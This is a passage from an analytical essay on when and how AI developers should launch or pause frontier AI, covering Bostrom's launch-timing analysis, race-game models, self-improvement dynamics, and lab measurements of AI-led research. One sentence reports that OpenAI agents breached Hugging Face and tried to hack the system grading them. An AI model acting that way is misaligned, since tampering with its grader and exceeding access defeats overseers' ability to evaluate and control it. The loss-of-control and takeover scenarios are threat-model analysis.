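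People also want things for themselves that a count of healthy years leaves out. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, mentioned that people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom agreed that concern for children favours a later launch, but thought that concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He suggested that AI could make the world easier to understand by explaining it better. He conceded that the wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis. This is a large concession, because concern for parents and concern for children offset each other only when those people are already alive, and the models include nothing to offset the wish for humanity to continue.

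Another commenter doubted that people strongly want humanity to survive, since they are having fewer children and doing little about climate change. But someone who wants no children may still want humanity to survive, and people may fail to act on climate change because each person's effort makes little difference.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who says that Bostrom greatly influenced his views on AI, makes a harsher criticism. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Häggström argues that readers will remember the surgery and the 170,000 daily deaths, but if anyone objects that the conclusion is reckless, Bostrom can say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Kulveit had made a similar complaint, and Bostrom admitted that people might well misuse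 the paper in this way.

Häggström also thinks that an average person would reject even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He does not favour the kind of paternalism that would override this preference for people's own good. He offers no survey to support his guess, and some evidence suggests that people value extra years highly. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. But those patients were deciding about their own lives, and someone who badly wants to live longer can still refuse to risk everyone else's life.

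Bostrom points out that an early launch is a better bet for people who are old, sick or poor than for those who are young and comfortable, and that a society which gives priority to its worst-off members should therefore wait less. This is the best reply to the claim that only reckless technologists could want to hurry. Because of these differences, no single launch date is best for everyone, and whoever chooses the date favours some people over others.

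### Riches or longer lives

The Stanford economist Charles Jones had already studied a similar trade-off between the benefits of AI and the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He starts with an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction for each year of use. How long people should use it depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

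If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, they should use the AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction would be about 1 in 3. But if well-being has an upper limit, however much people consume, they should stop much sooner. With a standard level of risk aversion (a coefficient of 2), they should use the AI for only 4.5 years and accept a total risk of 4 per cent.

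In a second model, people take the whole risk at once. They should go ahead if it is less than

1 − (well-being without AI) / (well-being with successful AI)

where well-being includes that of future generations, discounted over time. The table shows the highest acceptable risk in different cases. Halving the death rate means reducing it from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

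| Benefit of successful AI | Risk aversion about 1 | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

With risk aversion of 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because rich people gain little from becoming richer. Longer life justifies a much larger risk because, as Jones says, lower mortality and existential risk are "in the same units": both change people's chances of staying alive. Bostrom's high limits also depend on very long lives, and on the assumption that extra years lose their value slowly. A developer who expects a system to make people richer therefore has a much weaker case for taking risks than one with good evidence that it would make people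 live longer.

In this model, giving future generations more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens life. With infinite consumption and risk aversion of 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI does not lengthen life. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because future people would live longer too. These figures again assume a choice between building AI now and never building it. Jones notes that it may be better to delay until safety work can reduce the risk no further. If that is possible, later generations can have the longer lives at lower risk.

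Jones also mentions that the model treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, so they would accept less risk than the table allows.

### Humanity's timetable and one developer's choice

The fifth developer's decision differs from the ones in these models because the other four have asked for a delay, not a permanent ban. If they would agree in a year, going ahead today would bring the benefits forward by only one year, so the 97 per cent limit is irrelevant to that choice.

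The system discussed earlier has a 1 in 10 chance of becoming superintelligent. If a superintelligence would have a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone and would otherwise end nearly all deaths, launching a year earlier would save 5.6 million lives on average, or 9 per cent of a year's deaths. But the launch would also kill 80 million people on average. Waiting a year would therefore save more lives than it lost if safety work removed more than about 7 per cent of the risk, for example by lowering the chance that the launch kills everyone from 1 per cent to 0.92 per cent. Even so, 5.6 million is a great many people, so the four should be able to explain how they would use the year.

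The fifth might fear that the other four will never agree. Bostrom has a similar worry about official pauses. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting, each new group may find its own reasons for delay. If the four refused to say what would change their minds, the fifth would have some evidence that they will never agree. If they have named a test they would accept, the fifth should run it.

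Even a perfect calculation of the best launch date would not settle who may act on it. Bostrom writes as if the world could simply choose the date, then acknowledges that nobody fully controls it and that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. When Kulveit complained that the surgery comparison ignored the patient's wishes, Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that one can study the consequences of a choice separately from who should make it. One can, but a surgeon still needs the patient's permission to operate. Häggström complains that the paper contains "not a word about consent", and would require consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

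Bostrom discusses a developer acting alone only when he considers a pause. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use some of its lead for extra precautions. He also leaves the interests of future generations to later work, which he says "might never get done". A developer who cites the paper as permission to go ahead would therefore have to justify deciding on everyone's behalf and address the interests of people not yet born.

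## The view that developers should slow down together

Many developers accept that they should hold back if their rivals do the same. They think a joint slowdown would make everyone safer, but that a company that stopped alone would only lose its lead to a rival. Anthropic and its chief executive have stated this position most fully.

### What Anthropic offered in June

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that it would be good to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, to give society and alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend) time to keep up. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too and everyone could verify it.

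Anthropic asked for the ability to pause, and did not promise to stop before others could. Some readers still took the essay as a demand to stop. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported that the company was urging an industry-wide pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also described the essay as a call to slow down or pause.

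One company could stop immediately, but Anthropic thought this would mainly change which developer was ahead. If the least cautious developers caught up in the meantime, everyone might be less safe. A useful pause would require several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. This would be hard to arrange because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and any laboratory that secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that states can build such checks, but added that the necessary trust and equipment took decades to develop.

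### Amodei's three steps

By September Amodei wanted companies to slow down in earnest, and gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI's progress had recently sped up and could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second was that OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

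Amodei believed that even an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. To gain that time, he proposed that each frontier company first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally and has since started it. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify it.

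*‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all publicly agreed to the proposal by the evening of the day the essay appeared. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days earlier, and neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the proposal.

Coordination among companies also raises a legal problem, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei conceded that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, since companies that agree to release better models less often may be able to charge more for the old ones. A public limit on training that a regulator could inspect would be harder to abuse than a private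 agreement about releases.

### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, would have the United States pause before negotiating. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that the country should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious. The government should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government looked for ways to slow China down.

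Amodei and Lifland differ mainly about how much time safety work needs. If one or two years would be enough, democratic countries' existing lead might give them that time. Lifland thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. On that view, a slowdown without China would end before the work was done.

Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June that it would expect to join a verified pause. Amodei may have been rejecting only a pause without China, but a foreign government that read both documents could not be sure what Anthropic would do.

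Anthropic's first speed limit is also short. The company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the equivalent legal rule. Lifland reports that applying the longer wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, while the 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. Lifland still welcomes the experiment, partly because a company gains practice from it.

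Häggström is less patient. He first compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. Later, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he decided that 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50. His comparison leaves out Amodei's competitors, who are one of Amodei's reasons for not stopping. But Häggström is right that slowing down helps only if developers find out where the danger is before they reach it.

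### Asking for a pause while selling shares

Fudan University noted that Anthropic published its June essay days after it had reportedly filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO) at a valuation close to $1 trillion. By September, Anthropic was preparing for the IPO and, by many accounts, winning the race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, and asks why anyone should then let the industry regulate itself. He made the criticism more sharply in a newsletter published the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), writing that Amodei was very concerned but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO."

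The best reply is that a company can sincerely ask for a joint slowdown while it keeps racing. A government can build missiles while it negotiates to limit them, because it prefers a treaty to an arms race but prefers an arms race to being the only side without missiles. A company that believes a lone pause is useless would behave just as Anthropic has, and selling shares pays for the computers it needs to keep up. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and in November it delayed its next large training run.

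Support for restraint extends beyond one company's executives. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a count of the signatures on the July statement: 546 people from Anthropic (about 10 per cent of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (about 3 per cent) and 199 from Google (about 2 per cent). If the appeal had served only Anthropic's share sale, 350 people at its closest rival would probably not have signed it.

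This answers the charge of hypocrisy better than it answers Karpf's main point, which is that good motives are no protection when they conflict with self-interest. A share sale makes that conflict worse, because people who buy shares expecting rapid growth will lose money if the company later slows down, and they will resist a slowdown. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news of the training delay and the 14-day wait. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors expected the measures to be costly. A company that means to slow down under certain conditions should tell investors those conditions before it sells them shares.

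### Two games

Whether it makes sense for a developer to stop alone, or to keep racing when others stop, depends on how it ranks the possible outcomes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the choice for two states, each of which either pauses to make its system safe or races to build superintelligence. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of the system, which would be a catastrophe for both states. The paper bases this figure on surveys of AI researchers.

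A state gets 1 for winning safely and, if the winner takes everything, 0 when its rival wins safely. A catastrophe costs C. When C is 1, a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good. Suppose that the two are equally capable and that extra speed matters a great deal (the paper's uncertainty setting is 0.1). Each has a 50 per cent chance of winning if they make the same choice, but a state that races while its rival pauses has an 82 per cent chance. Racing alone is therefore worth

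0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C)

which is 0.57 when C is 1. The table gives one state's payoffs in that case.

| C = 1 | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Race | 0.57 | 0.28 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 0.28 each, although they would get 0.50 each if both paused. Promises to pause do not help, because each state would gain by breaking its own. The states need an outside penalty that makes racing alone worth less than 0.50.

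Now suppose that they come to believe a catastrophe would be three times as bad as a safe win is good.

| C = 3 | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| Race | 0.33 | −0.03 |

With these payoffs, the states are now in an assurance game, where each does better by pausing if it expects the other to pause. A state still does better by racing if it expects its rival to race, so two states that fear each other can end up in a race that neither wants. A state should pause if it thinks its rival is more than about 48 per cent likely to pause. If C were 6, a 13 per cent chance would be enough.

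One game changes into the other when C passes about 1.6. That threshold would drop to about 0.8 if losing safely were worth 0.3 instead of 0, because a state that expects to share in its rival's success has less reason to race. The states act on how bad they think a catastrophe would be, so a developer with convincing evidence of danger can make its own restraint safer by showing that evidence to its rivals.

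Roussel and colleagues think perceptions are moving in this direction. They cite opinion polls, the open letters, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the government safety institutes founded since. These are signs of concern, but none measures how a government would weigh a catastrophe against supremacy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's remark "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that one important player still puts a very high value on winning.

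The model also assumes that a pause removes all the risk. If a pause removed only half the risk and slowed a state down half as much, C would have to exceed about 2.3 before the dilemma became an assurance game. So the case for a joint pause is weaker if nobody knows how to use the time, which was Amodei's 2023 objection to pausing.

### How a race erodes safety

Besides pausing or racing, a developer can also cut safety work by degrees. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the precipice* (2016), which Roussel and colleagues credit as the first formal account of a race to the bottom in superintelligence. In their model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its system does not cause a disaster.

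Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing to another team that builds safely. If e is 1, a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. If e is 0.5, it is worth half as much as the team's own success. When capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the stable levels of safety are as follows (with a maximum of 1):

- If nobody knows any team's capability, each chooses 1/(n × e).
- If each team knows only its own capability, c, it chooses c/(1 + e × (n − 1)).
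- If every team's capability is public, the leader chooses its lead over the next team divided by e.

The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

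More teams and more enmity both raise the danger here, and information about who is ahead can raise it too. When nobody knows who is ahead, a team improves its chances only a little by giving up some safety. But when two teams know they are nearly level, each can win by being slightly less careful than the other, so they keep cutting safety until hardly any is left. A team that knows it is far ahead can be careful and still win, which is why full information is sometimes less dangerous than partial information.

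These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not a forecast of real disasters, but they are relevant to Amodei's embedded evaluators. In an assurance game, companies need to know whether the others have really slowed down, but *Racing to the precipice* gives a reason not to tell them exactly how capable each rival's models are. Evaluators could confirm that a company is keeping to a limit without publishing its position in the race.

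Karpf objects that outside monitors have little effect unless serious government penalties back them, as they do bank supervisors. He is right if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that gains by cheating will not stop just because others can see it. If they are in an assurance game, where each company prefers to slow down as long as the others do, reliable information may be enough. Since nobody knows which game the companies are in, relying on monitors alone would be unwise.

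### When rivals might attack

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind the usual case for an American race to superintelligence make the race self-defeating. Those assumptions are that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If a superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack American data centres before it was complete.

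Secrecy does not easily solve the problem, because China can steal the results and keep pace if it can spy on the project, and has more reason to attack if it cannot. Katzke and Futerman add that losing control of a system able to overpower every army would be catastrophic, and that even if the system stayed under control, its few operators would have enough power to overthrow their own government.

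They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each should then cooperate if it thinks the other is more than 11 per cent likely to do so. These payoffs illustrate their conclusion but don't support it, because a government that expected to win quickly and keep control would rank the outcomes differently. Their argument is strongest against people who say superintelligence would bring total dominance but still treat the race as ordinary competition.

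In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of attack as a deterrent. They expect that if one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, at first with covert interference and cyberattacks, and if necessary by striking data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

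Such a threat could provide the penalty that makes cooperation worthwhile in a prisoner's dilemma. In the first table, racing alone is worth 0.57 and a joint pause 0.50. A state would do better to join the pause if sabotage had more than about a 13 per cent chance of leaving the racer with nothing. But rivals must be able to detect the project in time, and a state that mistakes an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance could start a war. Private companies cannot lawfully make this threat, so they would have to rely on contracts and regulators.

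Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking a race.

### Whether "I will stop if you stop" justifies going on

A conditional promise shows what a developer would do in better circumstances, but not whether it may carry on in the present ones. Nate Soares, quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that a bridge would be "closed immediately" if experts disagreed about it as they do about AI, with some putting the chance of disaster at 2 to 20 per cent and others above 90. The owner would not be allowed to wait until other owners had closed theirs. The comparison fails if closing one bridge sends all the traffic over a worse one, so a company that carries on has to show that stopping would have a similar effect.

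A leader may be able to pause for a while without being overtaken. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state with an 88 per cent chance of winning when both states make the same choice still has a 62 per cent chance if it pauses while the other races. When C is 2, the leader does better to pause whatever its rival does, although the rival does better to race. Anthropic is right that a lone pause could change who leads, but a company six months ahead could pause for three months and still be ahead, and a company in third place has no lead to lose.

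The model gives developers who claim to act for everyone a reason to pause even if a rival races. With two equal states, pausing alone is better once C is above about 8.9. It lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 per cent, because the careful state may still win. A selfish government might put C below 8.9, but anyone who counts the deaths of eight billion people as a loss could hardly value winning at a ninth of that. The result depends on the pausing state remaining in the contest, because if it dropped out for good, the rival's system would be just as dangerous as before.

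If a developer has to continue so that others do not overtake it, that reason justifies only the speed needed to stay ahead, not widening the lead or using each new model to build the next as fast as possible. Lifland's fallback plan, to go as slowly as possible without losing, follows this rule.

The fifth developer cannot use the argument, because the other four have already stopped. If it then demands that every programmer who could assemble a self-improving agent stop too, its offer to stop amounts to a refusal, because nobody can meet that condition.

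### What a sincere offer contains

Katzke and Futerman explain that in a trust dilemma, one player can get the other to cooperate by credibly committing to cooperate if the other does. For that to work, the other player must know exactly what would count as cooperating. Anthropic wrote that a credible pause requires specifying what triggers it, what ends it and who adjudicates. Its June statement specified none of these. The statement's wording, "we expect that we would", is a prediction, which a company can abandon without breaking its word.

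A trigger should be something that outsiders can observe, such as a model completing a set share of research tasks without human help. A trigger such as "when the risks become too great" would leave the decision to the company that wants to keep going. The offer should also name the companies that must join. If it requires everyone "at or near the frontier" to stop, a developer can always point to another laboratory that has not agreed.

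Verification has to cover the training and internal use of models as well as their release, since a company could otherwise keep improving AI in private. This is why embedded evaluators are the most convincing part of Anthropic's position. Anthropic accepted them without waiting for its rivals, and they make a later promise easier to check. The companies would still need to agree on who settles disputes between the evaluators and a company, and on the penalty for cheating.

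A developer that offers to slow down if others do, but sets no date, can keep racing for years while the offer stands. A company could instead announce that it will stop training models above a stated size for six months from 1 March if four named rivals accept the same terms and admit the same evaluators by 1 February. Each rival could sign without going first, because the limit would bind nobody until all five had signed. If one refused, the others would at least know which company to press, and could decide whether to go ahead without it.

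## How fast self-improvement could run

A request to wait, or an offer to stop if others stop, is useful only if people have time to act on it. Suppose the fifth developer switches the system on, and the other four need three months to notice a problem, agree on what it means and get the system shut down. By then, the system will be about 19 per cent more capable if its capability doubles every year, and about 90 times as capable if it doubles every two weeks.

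People who agree about the ethics can therefore still disagree about the fifth developer. If improvement is slow, somebody can correct a mistaken launch, as with most engineering mistakes, but if it is fast, there may be no chance to correct it.

### When progress feeds on itself

The usual model comes from the economics of research. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains it before criticising it. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work it can do with a fixed amount of computing power. If AI does all the research, doubling A doubles the research workforce. The rate of progress is then

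dA/dt = k × A^(1 + λ − β)

where k sets the initial pace. The number λ is 1 if twice as many researchers get twice as much done, and lower if they duplicate one another's work. The number β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. If λ is larger than β, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the work, and progress speeds up on its own. If λ is smaller, progress fades.

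Progress speeds up if each doubling of total research effort yields more than one doubling of software capability, and slows down if it yields less. Suppose that the first doubling of capability takes a year and that researchers never duplicate work (λ = 1). If each doubling of effort yields two doublings of capability, the second doubling of capability takes 8.5 months, the third 6 months and the fourth 4.2 months. If it yields only half a doubling, the second, third and fourth take two, four and eight years.

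| Doublings of capability per doubling of effort | Time for the fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 2 years | 25 years |
| 0.5 | 16 years | 1,023 years |

A small difference in yield near the threshold has a large effect on the pace of improvement. Yields of 1.2 and 0.8 would be hard to tell apart in real data, but a thousandfold gain would take about 6 years at 1.2 and about 25 years at 0.8.

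With a yield of 2, the formula gives infinite capability after 41 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Something would slow the process first, but perhaps only after capability had grown enormously.

### The length of a cycle

Ord's main criticism is that the formula treats improvement as continuous. In practice an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can help with the next round. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time.

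He proves that capability can grow without limit in a finite time only if the rounds shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into that time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a process in 1985. If AI researchers ran on the chips they were improving, each doubling of chip speed would halve the time to the next. The first doubling might take two years, the second one year and the third six months, and capability would become infinite at the end of the fourth year. But if rounds have a minimum length, even one second, capability cannot become infinite in a finite time, however much each round adds.

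Ord thinks there is almost certainly a minimum length for each round of improvement. Developing a new generation of chip-making machines takes decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An agent can rewrite its scaffold, the code around its model, in seconds, but this changes only a small part of the system and would soon stop producing gains. Ord therefore expects growth to speed up while AI shortens the rounds, then continue at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off.

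A minimum length for each round does not make the process safe. If each round doubled capability and took a month, capability would still grow 4,096-fold in a year. In Ord's milder example, AI makes research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, and the world gets a decade of progress every year. Safety research, debate inside companies and legislation would probably not speed up as much. A race would also become harder to call off, because a three-month lead over rivals would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

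### Thorstad's doubts

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that nobody has given good enough evidence that self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He cites a 2014 model by Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks that growth this extreme needs extraordinary evidence, and that a period of fast growth does not provide it. For example, a well-known 1960 model extended the growth of the world's population and predicted an infinite population by 2026.

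He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of computer chip research fell 18-fold, and the industry kept doubling chip capacity every two years (Moore's law) only by spending far more on research.

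Research productivity does decline, and the model includes this as β. The chip figures suggest that the decline need not outweigh the growth of the workforce. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times in that period, while research effort grew 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore yielded about five doublings of capacity, far above the threshold of one. Under the model, progress would have sped up if chips had been able to do all the research on better chips. AI software may not behave the same way, and chip research also needed factories and capital, which more thinking could not have replaced. Still, the example shows that ideas can get much harder to find without ending an acceleration.

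Thorstad's other evidence is that huge increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in performance. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power produced roughly linear improvement.

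Ord points out that how fast chess programs appear to have improved depends on the scale used. Researchers rate them on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic, so each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. Steady progress in Elo points is therefore exponential progress in the odds. Neither scale is obviously right, and it is unclear how either relates to skill at AI research. Thorstad can fairly ask people who predict an explosion to say what they are measuring. Ord concedes much of this, since the standard model describes the efficiency of AI labour rather than its intelligence.

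Thorstad and Ord also agree that a short record can prove little. Thorstad criticises the philosopher David Chalmers for drawing a general law of growth from one case, the early success of Alan Turing. Ord shows mathematically that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve.

### Computing power, experiments and human judgement

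A process can go no faster than its slowest steps allow. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the work can be sped up and the rest cannot. However fast that part becomes, the whole algorithm will never run at more than ten times its original speed.

The time it takes to run experiments limits how much AI can speed up AI research. Suppose that coding takes 50 per cent of the time on a project, waiting for experiments 40 per cent and human decisions 10 per cent. If AI makes the coding 50 times faster, the whole project is only about twice as fast. If AI also makes the decisions 50 times faster, the project is about 2.4 times as fast as the original, because the experiments take as long as before. More efficient software could shorten the experiments too, but the largest ones would still need a great deal of computing power.

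Companies already see such limits. Anthropic reports that its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it, and that its staff have many more ideas than they can pursue. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) names computing power as another limit, which may matter more as others ease. Anthropic does not think the lack of human judgement would stop progress, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if people kept choosing every research direction, each could direct much more work.

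Thorstad's example allows a tenfold speed-up, the same rate that Ord considers dangerous. Both could be right, because bottlenecks might prevent an explosion but still leave AI progress too fast to supervise properly.

Researchers were divided before the latest evidence appeared. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked them about the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The typical respondent gave a 41 to 60 per cent chance that this argument was broadly correct. Across the survey's three related questions, the median respondent did not expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously.

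### What Anthropic measured

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company counted only the lines it could trace to Claude, so the true share may be higher, but a line count is a poor measure of how much the code matters. Engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, which Anthropic also thinks is too high.

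Anthropic also tests the quality of each new model's work by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The comparison between models is useful because they all did the same task. But the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up in real training. People also set the goal and decided how to measure success, which is often the hard part of research.

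Anthropic tried to test judgement too. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. It preferred the best model's suggestion 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. But in 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

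In a longer experiment, a team of Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent of it in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

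The broadest figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September. By August, Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into several hundred types. Claude investigated how staff did each type, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. "Leading" means that AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

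Claude was rating Claude's own role, which is an obvious weakness. If the model tends to exaggerate that role, a second copy may well do the same. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check the figures, which would help. The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is also a poorer guide to the pace of progress than it seems, because the tasks that AI takes over last may be the ones that hold up all the others.

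### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's latest figures, published in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), are for agents' success at particular tasks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents working without human help completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

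The task lengths are estimates of how long a person would have taken, so an error in them would put tasks in the wrong group. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded and left out cases with uncertain outcomes. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents. They may assign harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some progress, or learn to pick tasks that suit the agents, which would exaggerate it.

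The September report also shows that people still intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months, and that high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what agents wrote. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than people, but by mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

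Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that critics doubted Anthropic's June essay. A natural objection to all these figures is that they show faster coding under human control, which is very different from an AI building its own successor. The objection is fair for the code counts and the speed test, but less so for the 26 per cent figure, because Claude did most of the work on those tasks, though under human supervision. None of the measurements shows a closed loop, and neither company says it has one.

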